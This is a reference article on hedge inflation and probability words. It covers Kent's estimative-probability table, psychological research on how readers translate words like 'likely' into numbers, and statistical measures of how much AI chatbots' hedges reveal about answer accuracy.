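# Hedge inflation and the information carried by the uncertainty words of AI systems

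## Words for probability and what a hedge does

People who are unsure of something mostly say so with hedges, which are words or phrases such as "probably", "it's possible that" and "I think". Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to write from human text and hedge in the same way. Hedges are useful when they distinguish the statements a speaker is unsure of from the rest. Hedge inflation happens when speakers increasingly hedge statements that don't need it, so that each hedge tells the reader less. Intelligence analysts had trouble with hedges long before AI researchers did, and the best-known account comes from the CIA.

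In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior policymakers, on the chance that Yugoslavia would be invaded that year. Its drafters could not tell what the Kremlin would do, but they judged from the military and propaganda preparations of the Soviet satellite states that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, was among those who agreed to that wording. He directed the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, according to *Beacon and Warning* (2018).

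Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, probably the estimate's most important reader, asked him what odds "serious possibility" stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, the highest was 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

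The spread in his colleagues' interpretations troubled Kent more than the chairman's misreading. They had worked on the text together and approved it without agreeing on what its words meant. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered how many of the earlier ones had the same problem.

### Kent's table, the poets and the mathematicians

Kent and a fellow board member, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to match the words to numbers. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, then saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. On the second attempt, they started from the numbers and kept five steps between certainty and impossibility.

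| Expression | Chance that it is so | Give or take | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

The ranges don't quite meet (none covers 12 to 20%), and Kent's own explanations are slightly inconsistent. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not" but explained it as a chance of about 25%. These flaws matter little, because a reader who has seen the table will think of three in four on reading "probable", as Kent intended.

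Kent's table has no row for "possible." He reserved the word for important matters that were neither certain nor impossible and on which the writer could give no odds. He forbade any modifier, as in "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility." A bare "possible" would then alert the reader to make contingency plans. He also described hedge inflation in 1964, warning in brackets that the alert may fail if the writer has already dulled the reader with a lot of "possibles" of little consequence.

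Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the table. He called them the "poets" and counted himself among the "mathematicians". One poet objected that artificial definitions give language a bogus precision. The poets also wanted to keep loose phrases such as "may well" for cases where the evidence would never support "probably" but the writer still wished to lean one way. Kent considered this fudging, a way to suggest odds without committing to them. The poets' best argument was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and a reader who takes in only the general drift will miss a carefully chosen "probable". Kent conceded this and wrote that he deplored it. The claim can be tested by asking readers what they understood. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions.

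The mathematicians also ran into conflicting definitions. Photo-interpreters in the same intelligence community had already defined "possible" and "probable", and according to Kent, their "possible" matched his "probable" and their "probable" matched his "almost certain". Anyone reading both kinds of document would have needed to know both sets of definitions. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and resorted to pestering colleagues. Official word lists came later, and *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (Kantor, Egan and colleagues, 2017) compares several of them.

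### What counts as a hedge

Kent's terms are words of estimative probability, which are meant to state how likely something is. Hedges are a wider class, which *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) defines by their effect on the speaker's commitment. "Jane left the party, I think" puts forward the same claim as "Jane left the party", but the speaker takes less responsibility for it. Some hedges report a weak attitude ("I suspect", "if I'm not mistaken"), and others point to weak evidence ("apparently", "reportedly", "perhaps").

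A word like "probably" can be a hedge or the answer itself, depending on the question. It is a hedge in a reply to "Who left the party?" but the requested information in a reply to "How likely is it that Jane left?" Kent's analysts were mostly answering the second kind of question, since the 1951 estimate had the word "Probability" in its title, while chatbots mostly answer the first kind. In both cases, the reader needs to know what probability the word stands for.

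van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, works out what the hearer gains. A plain statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true. A hedge cancels that signal and substitutes a weaker one, and the hearer then has grounds, from the statement alone, for a belief no stronger than the one signalled. Without hedges, an unsure speaker would have to choose between silence and misleading people.

If a user asks a chatbot whether a prescription drug interacts with alcohol, "It probably does" is a hedged answer. Several other replies sound just as cautious but do something other than hedge.

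A disclaimer is a standing caution about the speaker or the subject, such as "I'm an AI and not a doctor, so please check with a pharmacist." A chatbot could attach it to every medical answer, good or bad, so it doesn't help the user tell which answers are doubtful. Van Elswyk makes a related point about "don't hold me to this", which shifts the blame for a mistake but doesn't indicate how well the speaker knows the matter.

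A refusal ("I can't give advice about medication") makes no claim about the drug, so there is nothing for a hedge to weaken. Refusals and hedges also seldom occur together. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models turn down requests, found no hedging in the coded refusals of any of 16 models. An honest "I don't know" is closer to a hedge because it reports uncertainty, but it gives the user no answer to rely on. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the published rules for how its models should behave, ranks giving no answer below a hedged right answer and above a hedged wrong one.

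Vagueness makes a claim less precise without weakening the speaker's commitment to it. Someone who says "The drug sort of changes how you handle alcohol" may be entirely sure of it. Round numbers work in a similar way. If a model is unsure how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, OpenAI's rules recommend "over 100 species" and count an exact 127 as a violation. The looser claim is more likely to be true, so a model can become more accurate by making less precise claims, without using a hedge.

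Polite softeners are hard to tell apart from expressions of real doubt because they use the same words. A chatbot that has a clear photograph of the label may write "I think you may have misread the dose" even when the dose is not in doubt. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a scoring guide that gives credit for "I think" and "it seems" on the grounds that they reduce the other person's urge to argue. Kent noticed that analysts wrote "we believe it likely" out of modesty. If "we believe" and "likely" are each read as a judgment of 75%, the phrase literally means about 56%, which no one intended, and he ruled that only "likely" should count. On van Elswyk's account, a polite softener leaves the hearer with grounds for a weaker claim than the speaker could have supported.

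AI researchers don't all count the same things as hedging. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has graders count counterarguments and caveats as well as statements of uncertainty. By that standard, "the tablets interact with alcohol, with the exception of the low-dose version" is partly hedged, although its writer may have no doubts. Two studies that report how often models hedge may therefore have counted different things. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) treats a qualification as defensive and unnecessary if it has no basis in the material and only makes the claim harder to fault, whereas ordinary caution points to a real limit in the evidence.

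### Four numbers behind one word

If the chatbot says "the drug probably interacts with alcohol," someone who asks what "probably" means could be asking about any of four quantities. The figures below are invented to show how much these quantities can differ.

| Quantity | How to find it | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability meant | Ask the speaker, or look up the convention the speaker follows | 75% |
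| Internal confidence | Put the question to the model again many times and see how often it gives a conflicting answer | 95% |
| Marker accuracy | Collect the model's "probably" statements and count how many are correct | 60% |
| Probability understood | Ask the reader | 50% |

The chairman wanted to know what probability Kent meant. You can ask a person that directly. What a language model means is harder to define, because a percentage it gives on request is one more piece of output, and nothing guarantees that the same number lay behind its choice of "probably". There also isn't always a convention that links the words to numbers. In the October 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI suggests "I think", "I believe" and "it might be" for a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong, and tells models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them.

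Internal confidence is how strongly the model holds the answer. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimate it by drawing further answers to the same question and having another model check whether each one contradicts the original sentence. The confidence is the share of answers that don't contradict it, so if one in twenty does, the figure is 95%. Averaging this figure over all the sentences in which a model uses "probably" gives the confidence that typically accompanies the word. A high figure doesn't prove that an answer is true, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

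*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines marker accuracy as the share of answers containing a given word that are correct, for a particular model and set of questions with known answers. If the chatbot wrote "probably" in 100 answers and 60 were right, the marker accuracy is 60%. This figure describes the group of answers, since any single claim, such as that a drug interacts with alcohol, is either true or false. It also applies only to that set of questions, and the same model's "probably" answers might be right far more often in geography than in pharmacology.

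The last quantity is what the reader takes away, and with "serious possibility" it was the source of the original embarrassment.

Each gap between these numbers needs a different fix. The gap between the reader's 50% and the intended 75% is Kent's problem, and a shared table could in principle close it. The gap between 95% and 75% means that the model's wording understates its own confidence. A glossary can't close the gap between 95% and 60%, because the model is using its words consistently but is wrong too often. The errors can also cancel, so a better understanding of what the speaker means helps only if the speaker's probabilities are accurate. In this example, the reader who took "probably" to mean 50% ended up nearer to the true rate of 60% than a reader who used Kent's table and correctly took it to mean 75%.

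### Calibration, base rates and what a reader should believe

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A speaker who means 75% by "probably" is calibrated on that word if about 75 of every 100 such statements are true. The chatbot in the example is overconfident because only 60 of every 100 are true. Liu and Cohan use the term "faithful calibration" for a separate property, the match between a chatbot's words and its internal confidence.

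A calibrated hedge is informative only if the accuracy of the answers containing it differs from the base rate, which is the share of all the speaker's answers that are right, hedged or not. Suppose that 85% of the chatbot's answers about drug interactions are right overall, but only 60% of those containing "probably" are. A reader who knows both figures should lower their confidence from 85% to 60% on seeing the word. If the overall share were also 60%, the word should not change the reader's confidence. Similarly, if a chatbot is right on 75% of its answers and writes "probably" in every one, its use of the word fits Kent's table perfectly, but a reader who already knows its record learns nothing from it.

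When should a hedge from an analyst or a machine change what a reader believes? Van Elswyk argues that hearers can rely on people's hedges because a social norm forbids speakers to signal a stronger position than they hold, and most speakers follow it out of habit or to avoid blame and damage to their reputations. Whether training gives a language model anything equivalent is an open empirical question. Even full compliance would not guarantee informative hedges, because the norm forbids overstatement but permits understatement. Someone who knows that Jane left can say "I think she left" without breaking the norm, and a speaker who did this all the time would produce hedge inflation.

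van Elswyk does allow a way out for the hearer. Someone who has learned from experience that a particular speaker says "probably" about things they know for certain can rightly believe more than the word alone would support. This is what marker accuracy would supply for a chatbot, if users had it. Few do, since a user rarely finds out which of last month's answers were correct.

A change in belief may also make no difference to what the reader does. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence the user's behaviour. The example does not clearly meet that standard, because a patient who would skip the drink at an 85% chance of an interaction would very likely skip it at 60% too.

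## How people turn probability words into numbers

Kent found out what "serious possibility" meant to his colleagues by asking each of them for odds. Psychologists have used much the same method since the 1960s, with larger groups and many more words. Their studies show that groups of readers agree fairly well on average, but individual readers differ a great deal and mostly don't realise it.

### Points, ranges and curves

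The simplest measure is a point estimate, a single number for each word. Mosteller and Youtz (1994), in *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions*, archived a survey in which science writers gave a percentage for each of 52 expressions. A point estimate doesn't show the range of probabilities a reader would accept for a word. Two people may both write 70% for "likely" even though one would accept anything from 50% to 90% and the other would object to 60%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities*, therefore asked readers for a minimum, a best and a maximum estimate of what a report's authors meant, while testing an official US word list.

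A membership function is more detailed than a range because it records how well a word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), whereas a range treats every number inside it as equally good. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, obtained such functions from 20 graduate students without using any numbers. A computer screen showed a phrase above a spinner with a red sector and a yellow one, and the size of the yellow sector set the probability of landing on yellow. The student moved an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase described that probability. Each phrase appeared with six different spinners, and the six ratings traced its membership function.

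In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, could replace a phrase. An invented reader's ratings for "likely", on a scale from 0 to 1, might look like this.

| Probability | 0–40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
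|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well "likely" fits | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The curve peaks at 70%, which is this reader's best single number, and it stays above zero from 50% to 90%, which is the range. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, describe two measures that use the whole curve. The location *W* is the average of the probabilities *p*, with each one weighted by its membership value *μ(p)*. The spread *V* works like a standard deviation. For a table of ratings, the formulas are:

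*W* = Σ *p·μ(p)* / Σ *μ(p)*

*V*² = Σ (*p* − *W*)²*·μ(p)* / Σ *μ(p)*

Here the membership values add up to 3.0 and the weighted probabilities to 2.16, so *W* is 0.72. The weighted squared distances add up to 0.0368, which makes *V*² about 0.012 and *V* about 0.11. For this reader, "likely" centres on 72%, with a spread of about 11 percentage points. The centre lies slightly above the peak because the curve falls more slowly on the high side.

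A membership function shows how well a reader thinks a word describes each probability, not how often the reader expects a speaker to have that probability in mind. Unlike the values in a probability distribution, these values don't have to add up to 1, and a reader can give several probabilities the highest rating.

The measured vagueness of a phrase depends partly on the method. Rapoport and colleagues also had the students compare two spinners at a time and say which one the phrase described better. The curves from the two methods had similar shapes, but the single-spinner ratings made the phrase look vaguer in 52 of 100 cases and less vague in only about a dozen. The comparisons agreed slightly better with a separate ranking task, so they may be more accurate. The overall reading of a phrase seems to depend less on the method. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*,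 Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz measured 18 expressions in three ways and got closely matching results.

### One reader and another

Individual readers interpret probability words fairly consistently. When Rapoport and colleagues repeated the ratings in a second session, usually a day or two later, each student's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.86 on average. But a reader often takes a single word to cover a wide range of probabilities. In a 1986 experiment that Wallsten and Budescu review, the typical reader's range was about 10 points for "almost certain" and more than 50 points for "possible".

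The bands also differ from person to person. In another experiment in their review, 20 people described 11 spinner probabilities in their own words and used 111 different phrases. The curves vary in shape too. For "unlikely", two thirds rose to a peak and then fell, while a quarter only fell from the lowest probability onwards. A reader whose curve only falls would call a 2% chance a perfect example of "unlikely", but one whose curve has a peak might find 2% too low for the word.

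In 1982, Ruth Beyth-Marom sorted 19 probability terms into seven numerical ranges as a possible standard scale. She also found, according to Wallsten and Budescu, that political forecasters' numbers for most expressions varied more when the words appeared in a specific context than when they stood alone. This is probably because people interpret the same context differently and adjust the word's meaning to fit. If so, studies that present words in isolation understate how much readers of real reports disagree about what the words mean.

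### Averages from 20 studies

Group averages are surprisingly stable, given how much individuals differ. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, mainly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, despite differences in the questions, instructions and context. They also reviewed evidence that meanings had stayed stable over 20 years.

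They found that adding "very" or a negation such as "un-" roughly halves an expression's distance from the end of the scale. A negation also moves the expression to the opposite end. If readers put "likely" at 70%, which is 30 points from the top, then "very likely" should be 15 points from the top, at 85%, and "unlikely" 15 points from the bottom, at 15%. Adding "very" to "unlikely" halves the distance again, to 7 or 8%.

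"Unlikely" is therefore not the mirror image of "likely", since under this rule the two readings add up to 85% rather than 100%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, calculated the sum from Mosteller and Youtz's averages and found the same 15-point shortfall. *Ratings of Orally Presented Verbal Expressions of Probability by a Heterogeneous Sample* (1992) reports a similar imbalance among 966 Australian adults, who on average placed positive words closer to the middle of the scale than the matching negative words. So a forecaster who says "rain is likely" suggests about a 70% chance of rain, while one who says "a dry day is unlikely" suggests about 85%.

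Readers also leave some room for error when a speaker claims certainty. "Certain" averaged only 95% in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on about four decades of this research, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) reports that people trusted the plain statement that Jack has two cars more than the statement that this is certain. His explanation is that mentioning certainty hints that somebody had doubts.

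The main exception to the stable averages was "possible", which meant different things to different people. Petridis and colleagues describe human data in which some readers put it near zero and others near 50%, so the average of about 37% represents neither group. The 40 curves that Rapoport and colleagues collected for the word were just as mixed. Twenty-two had a single peak, six rose steadily, three fell steadily, and nine fitted no obvious meaning.

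A classroom exercise by Teigen suggests why. Students heard about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. Most completed the sentence "it is possible to win..." with $1,000, and then gave the same answer for "it is almost impossible to win...". "Possible" can mean only that an outcome isn't ruled out, however remote, or that it has a realistic chance of happening, and readers can't tell from the word alone which the speaker means. Kent had reason to leave it out of the table. Language models also differ more on "possible" than on any other word that Petridis and colleagues tried.

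People's best estimates vary more for negative words, which suggest an outcome won't happen, such as "unlikely", than for positive words like "likely", according to *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel. This is true even though negative words sit nearer the end of the scale, which should leave less room to disagree. Petridis and colleagues summarise an analysis by Smithson and colleagues, which found that negative wording reduces precision regardless of any shift in the average. One suggested explanation is that people find it harder to put a number on something not happening. In an extreme case, readers in one study translated "not certain" into anything from 5% to 70%, according to Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022).

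### What shifts a reading

Readers give the same probability word a higher number when they think the event is more common. Weather forecasters are a good test because the US National Weather Service defined "chance" as a 30, 40 or 50% probability of rain. In the 1986 research that Wallsten and Budescu describe, forecasters did not carry this definition over to medicine. They took "chance" to mean 39% on average when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained and not broken, which is very common, but 18% when it referred to life-threatening effects of a flu shot, which are rare.

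This kind of adjustment can be sensible. If a nurse mentions "a chance" of a severe reaction to a vaccine, a patient who knows that such reactions are very rare has good reason to doubt that the nurse means 40%. But if the speaker already allowed for the event's rarity when choosing the word, a listener who lowers the number again counts the base rate twice.

The effect of severity is less clear. Weber and Hilton found in 1990 that people assigned higher probabilities to the same phrase when the medical consequences were worse. They pointed out that serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, so severity and base rate are hard to separate. A year later, Sutherland and colleagues found that cancer patients interpreted probability words similarly whether the side effect of a transfusion was illness or death.

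Politeness may explain some of the inconsistency. Teigen notes that a doctor may say a tumour is "possibly" malignant while thinking that it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement and read a higher probability into the word than they would in a harmless context, but those who take it literally will infer too low a figure. Dhami and Mandel cite research in which tactful wording led people to judge more severe events less probable than milder ones. Severity can evidently raise or lower the probability people infer, depending on whether they correct for tact.

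Two studies in Wallsten and Budescu's review found that people who received a forecast in words generally took it to mean something closer to 50% than the forecaster had intended. Readers therefore tend to take "very likely" as a lower probability than the forecaster meant, and "very unlikely" as a higher one.

All these findings concern events that either happen or don't. People use "likely" differently when the outcome is an amount. In a study that Teigen describes, people saw a probability distribution for the cost of a highway. The central band, from $100 million to $110 million, had a probability of only 16%, but 79% of people called a cost in that band likely. Few called a cost in either tail likely, although each tail also had a 16% probability. People seem to have used "likely" for the typical value. A figure such as 70% is therefore a poor guide to what "the road is likely to cost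 $105 million" means.

### "A chance" and "doubtful"

Suppose two doctors both believe a treatment has a 30% probability of working. One tells the patient there is a chance it will help, and the other says that is doubtful. The first doctor draws attention to success and the second to failure. Teigen calls this property of probability words directionality. "A chance" and "possible" point towards the outcome, while "doubtful" and "uncertain" point away from it.

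Teigen and Wibecke Brun devised a test in the 1990s for whether a probability word points toward an event or against it. They asked people to complete sentences that contained a probability word and ended in "because". After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because...", people give reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. After "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because...", they give reasons against a rise, such as the opening of new oil fields. People who disagree about what number a word means still largely agree about its direction.

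When people judge a forecast afterwards, whether its wording points towards or away from the outcome can matter more than the probability it conveys. Teigen described two imaginary forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. A second group learned that the price had reached $20, and two thirds of them judged the first forecaster to have been more right, because "possible" pointed towards that outcome.

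Whether a phrase is positive or negative also affects decisions. In a 1999 study by Teigen and Brun, people favoured a treatment with "some possibility" of helping but not one whose benefit was "somewhat uncertain". Dhami and Mandel report that a positive phrase led more people to recommend a treatment than a negative phrase did, even though people typically read the positive phrase as a lower probability. They also cite a study in which positive wording about a climate risk made people take more precautions, including unnecessary ones. A patient who hears "there's a chance" may therefore feel encouraged when the doctor didn't intend it. A speaker can also encourage or discourage deliberately without changing the stated probability, which makes the effect hard to detect.

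### Why people don't notice the disagreement

In 1988, Brun and Teigen asked medical doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range wide enough to contain 90% of the numbers other doctors would assign to it. On average, the ranges contained less than 65% of them. The doctors knew that their colleagues differed but underestimated by how much. Auditors made a similar error in a 1994 study by Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson, where their 90% ranges contained an average of 56% of the individual estimates across 23 phrases.

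Ho and colleagues attribute the problem to a naive assumption that other people read the words as we do. The assumption is easy to make because a person's own reading changes little from day to day, so it feels like the meaning of the word. Agreement about whether a word is encouraging or discouraging probably also helps hide the problem. If a doctor says recovery is possible and the patient feels encouraged, the conversation seems to have succeeded, even if one is thinking of 5% and the other of 70%.

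Events seldom reveal that a listener has misunderstood a probability word. If a forecaster says rain is "likely" and it rains, a listener who took the word to mean 60% and one who took it to mean 90% will both feel that they understood. Only a long record of forecasts could show which listener was closer to what the forecaster meant. Budescu and Wallsten called the result the "illusion of communication". Dhami and Mandel cite evidence that whether people think they have communicated successfully is unrelated to whether they have.

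### Words or numbers

In a 1993 survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 65% preferred to express uncertainty to others in words, but 70% preferred to receive it as numbers. About a third held both preferences, and almost nobody preferred to give numbers and receive words. People find words easier and more natural to use, but they want precision from others, perhaps because they know that other people choose words differently.

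Words have advantages besides convenience. A vague word suits a vague opinion, while saying "62%" makes a speaker with only a hunch appear to know more than they do. Words also convey direction more clearly than numbers, which Teigen argues makes them in a way more informative for someone who has to decide. Using words doesn't seem to make the speaker's own judgment much worse. In the experiments that Wallsten and Budescu review, people revised their opinions about equally well in words and in numbers, though they were somewhat more overconfident when using words to judge whether factual statements were true.

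Dhami and Mandel's case for numbers over words rests mostly on how people interpret, combine and check forecasts. The average person regularly uses no more than about ten probability terms, too few for fine distinctions. Readers take words meant to convey probabilities below 10% to mean much higher ones. People also average and multiply probabilities less accurately when they receive them as words. Two verbal forecasts push them towards more extreme conclusions than two numerical ones, apparently because they count the verbal forecasts instead of averaging them. Finally, anyone can score a numerical forecast against the outcome. Some speakers may prefer words because they avoid this scoring, but they then miss the feedback they need to improve.

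Dhami and Mandel find little support for the common argument that words are better because many people are bad with numbers. People with weaker numerical skills also have more trouble distinguishing between probability words, so replacing numbers with words doesn't spare them the difficulty. In one study, numerical skill didn't affect how understandable or useful people found numerical information about a medical treatment.

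Numbers have problems too. Wallsten and Budescu report that context changes the meaning of numbers as well as words, though less is known about how much. Ranges such as "60 to 80%" can mislead because some readers think one end is the most likely value. And neither a precise number nor Kent's table helps a reader much if the speaker's probabilities are wrong.

Dhami and Mandel conclude that words are adequate, and may even be ideal, for most everyday conversation, and that precise numbers are better when a decision has serious consequences. They concede that precise numbers may not be feasible for problems with many uncertainties. The evidence supports that division fairly well. Words can convey advice, which is the strongest point in their favour, but a doctor can give the number and then the advice in a separate sentence. The order probably matters, since Dhami and Mandel cite a study in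 which forecasters who turned out to be wrong lost more credibility if they had said "unlikely, 20%" than if they had put the number first.

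## Measuring how much a hedge tells the reader

A hedge warns the reader of errors only if the speaker uses it more often on wrong answers than on right ones. With those two rates and the overall error rate, a reader can work out how much less to trust a hedged answer, and a researcher can score how useful the hedge is. The common scores measure different things, so it helps to apply them all to the same set of answers.

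### Five models and 1,169 answers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 142 factual questions. They asked each question once in full and once without the detail that identified its subject, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They pre-registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers.

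The models' only instructions were to answer accurately and concisely, so any hedges were the kind an ordinary user would see. Two raters marked the answers right or wrong and sorted their wording into three levels. "I think" and "might" counted as hedged, and "definitely" as assertive. The middle level included both plain statements and words such as "likely" and "generally", so some answers that the study treats as unhedged contain what most people would call a hedge.

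The models answered 98% of the full questions and 66% of the incomplete ones, and mostly asked for clarification on the rest. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 | 40.2% |
| All answers | 518 | 651 | 1,169 | 44.3% |

Sadi and colleagues published the rates of 64.0% and 40.2%. The reconstructed counts are this reference's own calculations, as are the likelihood ratios, bits, Brier terms and costs derived from them below.

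The 44% error rate is much higher than most users would encounter, because half the questions lacked a key detail, some came from a collection designed to make models answer wrongly, and 14 referred to multiple-choice options that the models weren't given. The raters at first agreed only moderately on how to code the hedges. They agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again. The results may not apply to other models or to ordinary questions, but they are good enough to show how the measures work.

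### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

A reader who knows only the base rate should give each answer a 44.3% chance of being wrong. On seeing a hedge, the reader can revise that figure with Bayes' rule. The calculation is simplest in odds, the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right. Here the starting odds are 518 to 651, or 0.80.

odds of wrong, given a hedge = starting odds × (hedge rate on wrong answers ÷ hedge rate on right answers)

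The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In this study, the models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, a ratio of about 2.2. A hedge therefore raises the odds of error from 0.80 to 1.78, which is a 64% chance of error. The models left 75.3% of wrong answers and 88.9% of right ones unhedged, a ratio of 0.85, so the absence of a hedge lowers the chance of error to 40.2%.

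Doctors judge diagnostic tests the same way. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough guide in which a ratio between 2 and 5 means a small increase in the likelihood of disease, and one between 0.5 and 1 means a minimal decrease. By that standard, a hedge from these models slightly raises the likelihood that the answer is wrong, and a plain statement barely lowers it.

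The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the base rate, so a reader can combine it with whatever base rate applies. *BIMS-GA* reports a biomarker panel for pancreatic cancer with a ratio of 7.7. A positive result was right 90% of the time in the original samples, many of which came from tumours, but would be right only 46% of the time in a group where one person in ten had the disease. Similarly, if a chatbot was wrong on only 5% of its answers and its hedges had a ratio of 2.2, a hedge would raise the chance of error to about 10%, so the reader would still have good reason to believe the answer.

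This works only if the two hedge rates stay the same in the new setting, but they changed in the study. On full questions, the models hedged 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones, a ratio of 2.7. On incomplete questions, which lacked a key detail, the rates were 27.3% and 16.4%, a ratio of 1.7. Both rates rose, but the rate for right answers rose more.

The likelihood ratio also doesn't measure how often a model uses the hedge. Suppose a model writes "I'm really not sure" on 1% of its wrong answers and 0.05% of its right ones. The ratio is 20, which is high, but 99% of the wrong answers come without the hedge.

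### Information in bits

Mutual information takes account of both how strong a warning is and how often it comes. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, builds it up from surprise. The surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p*, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. Entropy is the average surprise, and it measures how uncertain someone is before they learn the outcome. If an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, the entropy is:

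*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

At a 44.3% error rate the entropy is 0.991 bits, close to the maximum of one bit for a question with two possible outcomes. The chance of error is 64.0% with a hedge and 40.2% without one, which gives entropies of 0.943 and 0.972 bits. Hedges appear on 17% of answers, so the average entropy left after reading the wording is 0.967 bits.

The difference, about 0.023 bits, is the hedge's information value, meaning the mutual information between the hedge and the correctness of the answer. The models' hedging removes about 2.4% of the reader's uncertainty, whereas a perfect marker would remove all 0.991 bits. The information value is 0.028 bits on full questions and 0.013 on incomplete ones, so the hedges carried less than half as much information on the incomplete questions, where the models were more often wrong.

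Benish also gives a formula for the information in a single test result. By that measure, a hedge supplies 0.11 bits and the absence of one supplies 0.005 bits. Most of the information therefore comes from the minority of answers that contain a hedge.

Mutual information depends on the base rate of errors. If the same models were wrong on 5% of answers but hedged wrong answers and right answers each at the same rate as before, the information would fall to about 0.005 bits, partly because a reader who expects 95% of answers to be right starts with only 0.29 bits of uncertainty.

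Mutual information also doesn't distinguish hedging wrong answers from hedging right ones. A model that hedged all its right answers and none of its wrong ones would get a perfect score, because a reader who had worked out the pattern could tell which answers to trust, even though every other reader would trust the wrong ones. Mutual information is therefore an upper limit on what a reader could learn from a hedge if they knew the speaker's record.

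### Calibrated but uninformative

Where a speaker gives numbers, researchers often use the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

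Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose the speaker uses several markers. For each one, let *w* be the share of answers that carry it, *p* the probability it states and *q* the share of those answers that are right. Let *b* be the share of all answers that are right. Then:

reliability = Σ *w*(*p* − *q*)²

resolution = Σ *w*(*q* − *b*)²

uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*)

Despite its name, reliability measures error, and 0 means perfect calibration. Resolution measures how far each marker's accuracy is from the base rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the speaker is right.

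*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split from the average score for each marker. A share *q* of the answers with a given marker are right and score (*p* − 1)² each, while the rest are wrong and score *p*² each. The average for that marker is therefore *q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Averaged over all the markers, the first term is reliability and the second is uncertainty minus resolution.

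A chatbot that writes a perfectly calibrated "probably" in every answer has zero resolution, because the word doesn't help a reader decide which answers to trust. For a speaker who says "70% likely" of everything and is right 70% of the time, *p*, *q* and *b* are all 0.7, so reliability is zero, which is perfect, and resolution is also zero. The Brier score is 0.21, all of it from the uncertainty term. Another speaker is also right 70% of the time overall, but says "90%" of half their statements and "50%" of the others, and is right at exactly those rates. This speaker is just as well calibrated, but their hedges separate the more reliable statements from the less reliable ones, which gives a resolution of 0.04 and a better Brier score of 0.17.

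An uninformative speaker can have a lower calibration error than an informative one. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, imagine a model that gets half its answers right. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% produces a calibration error of zero. Giving 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one produces an error of 0.25, even though a reader who trusted only the answers above 50% would never make a mistake.

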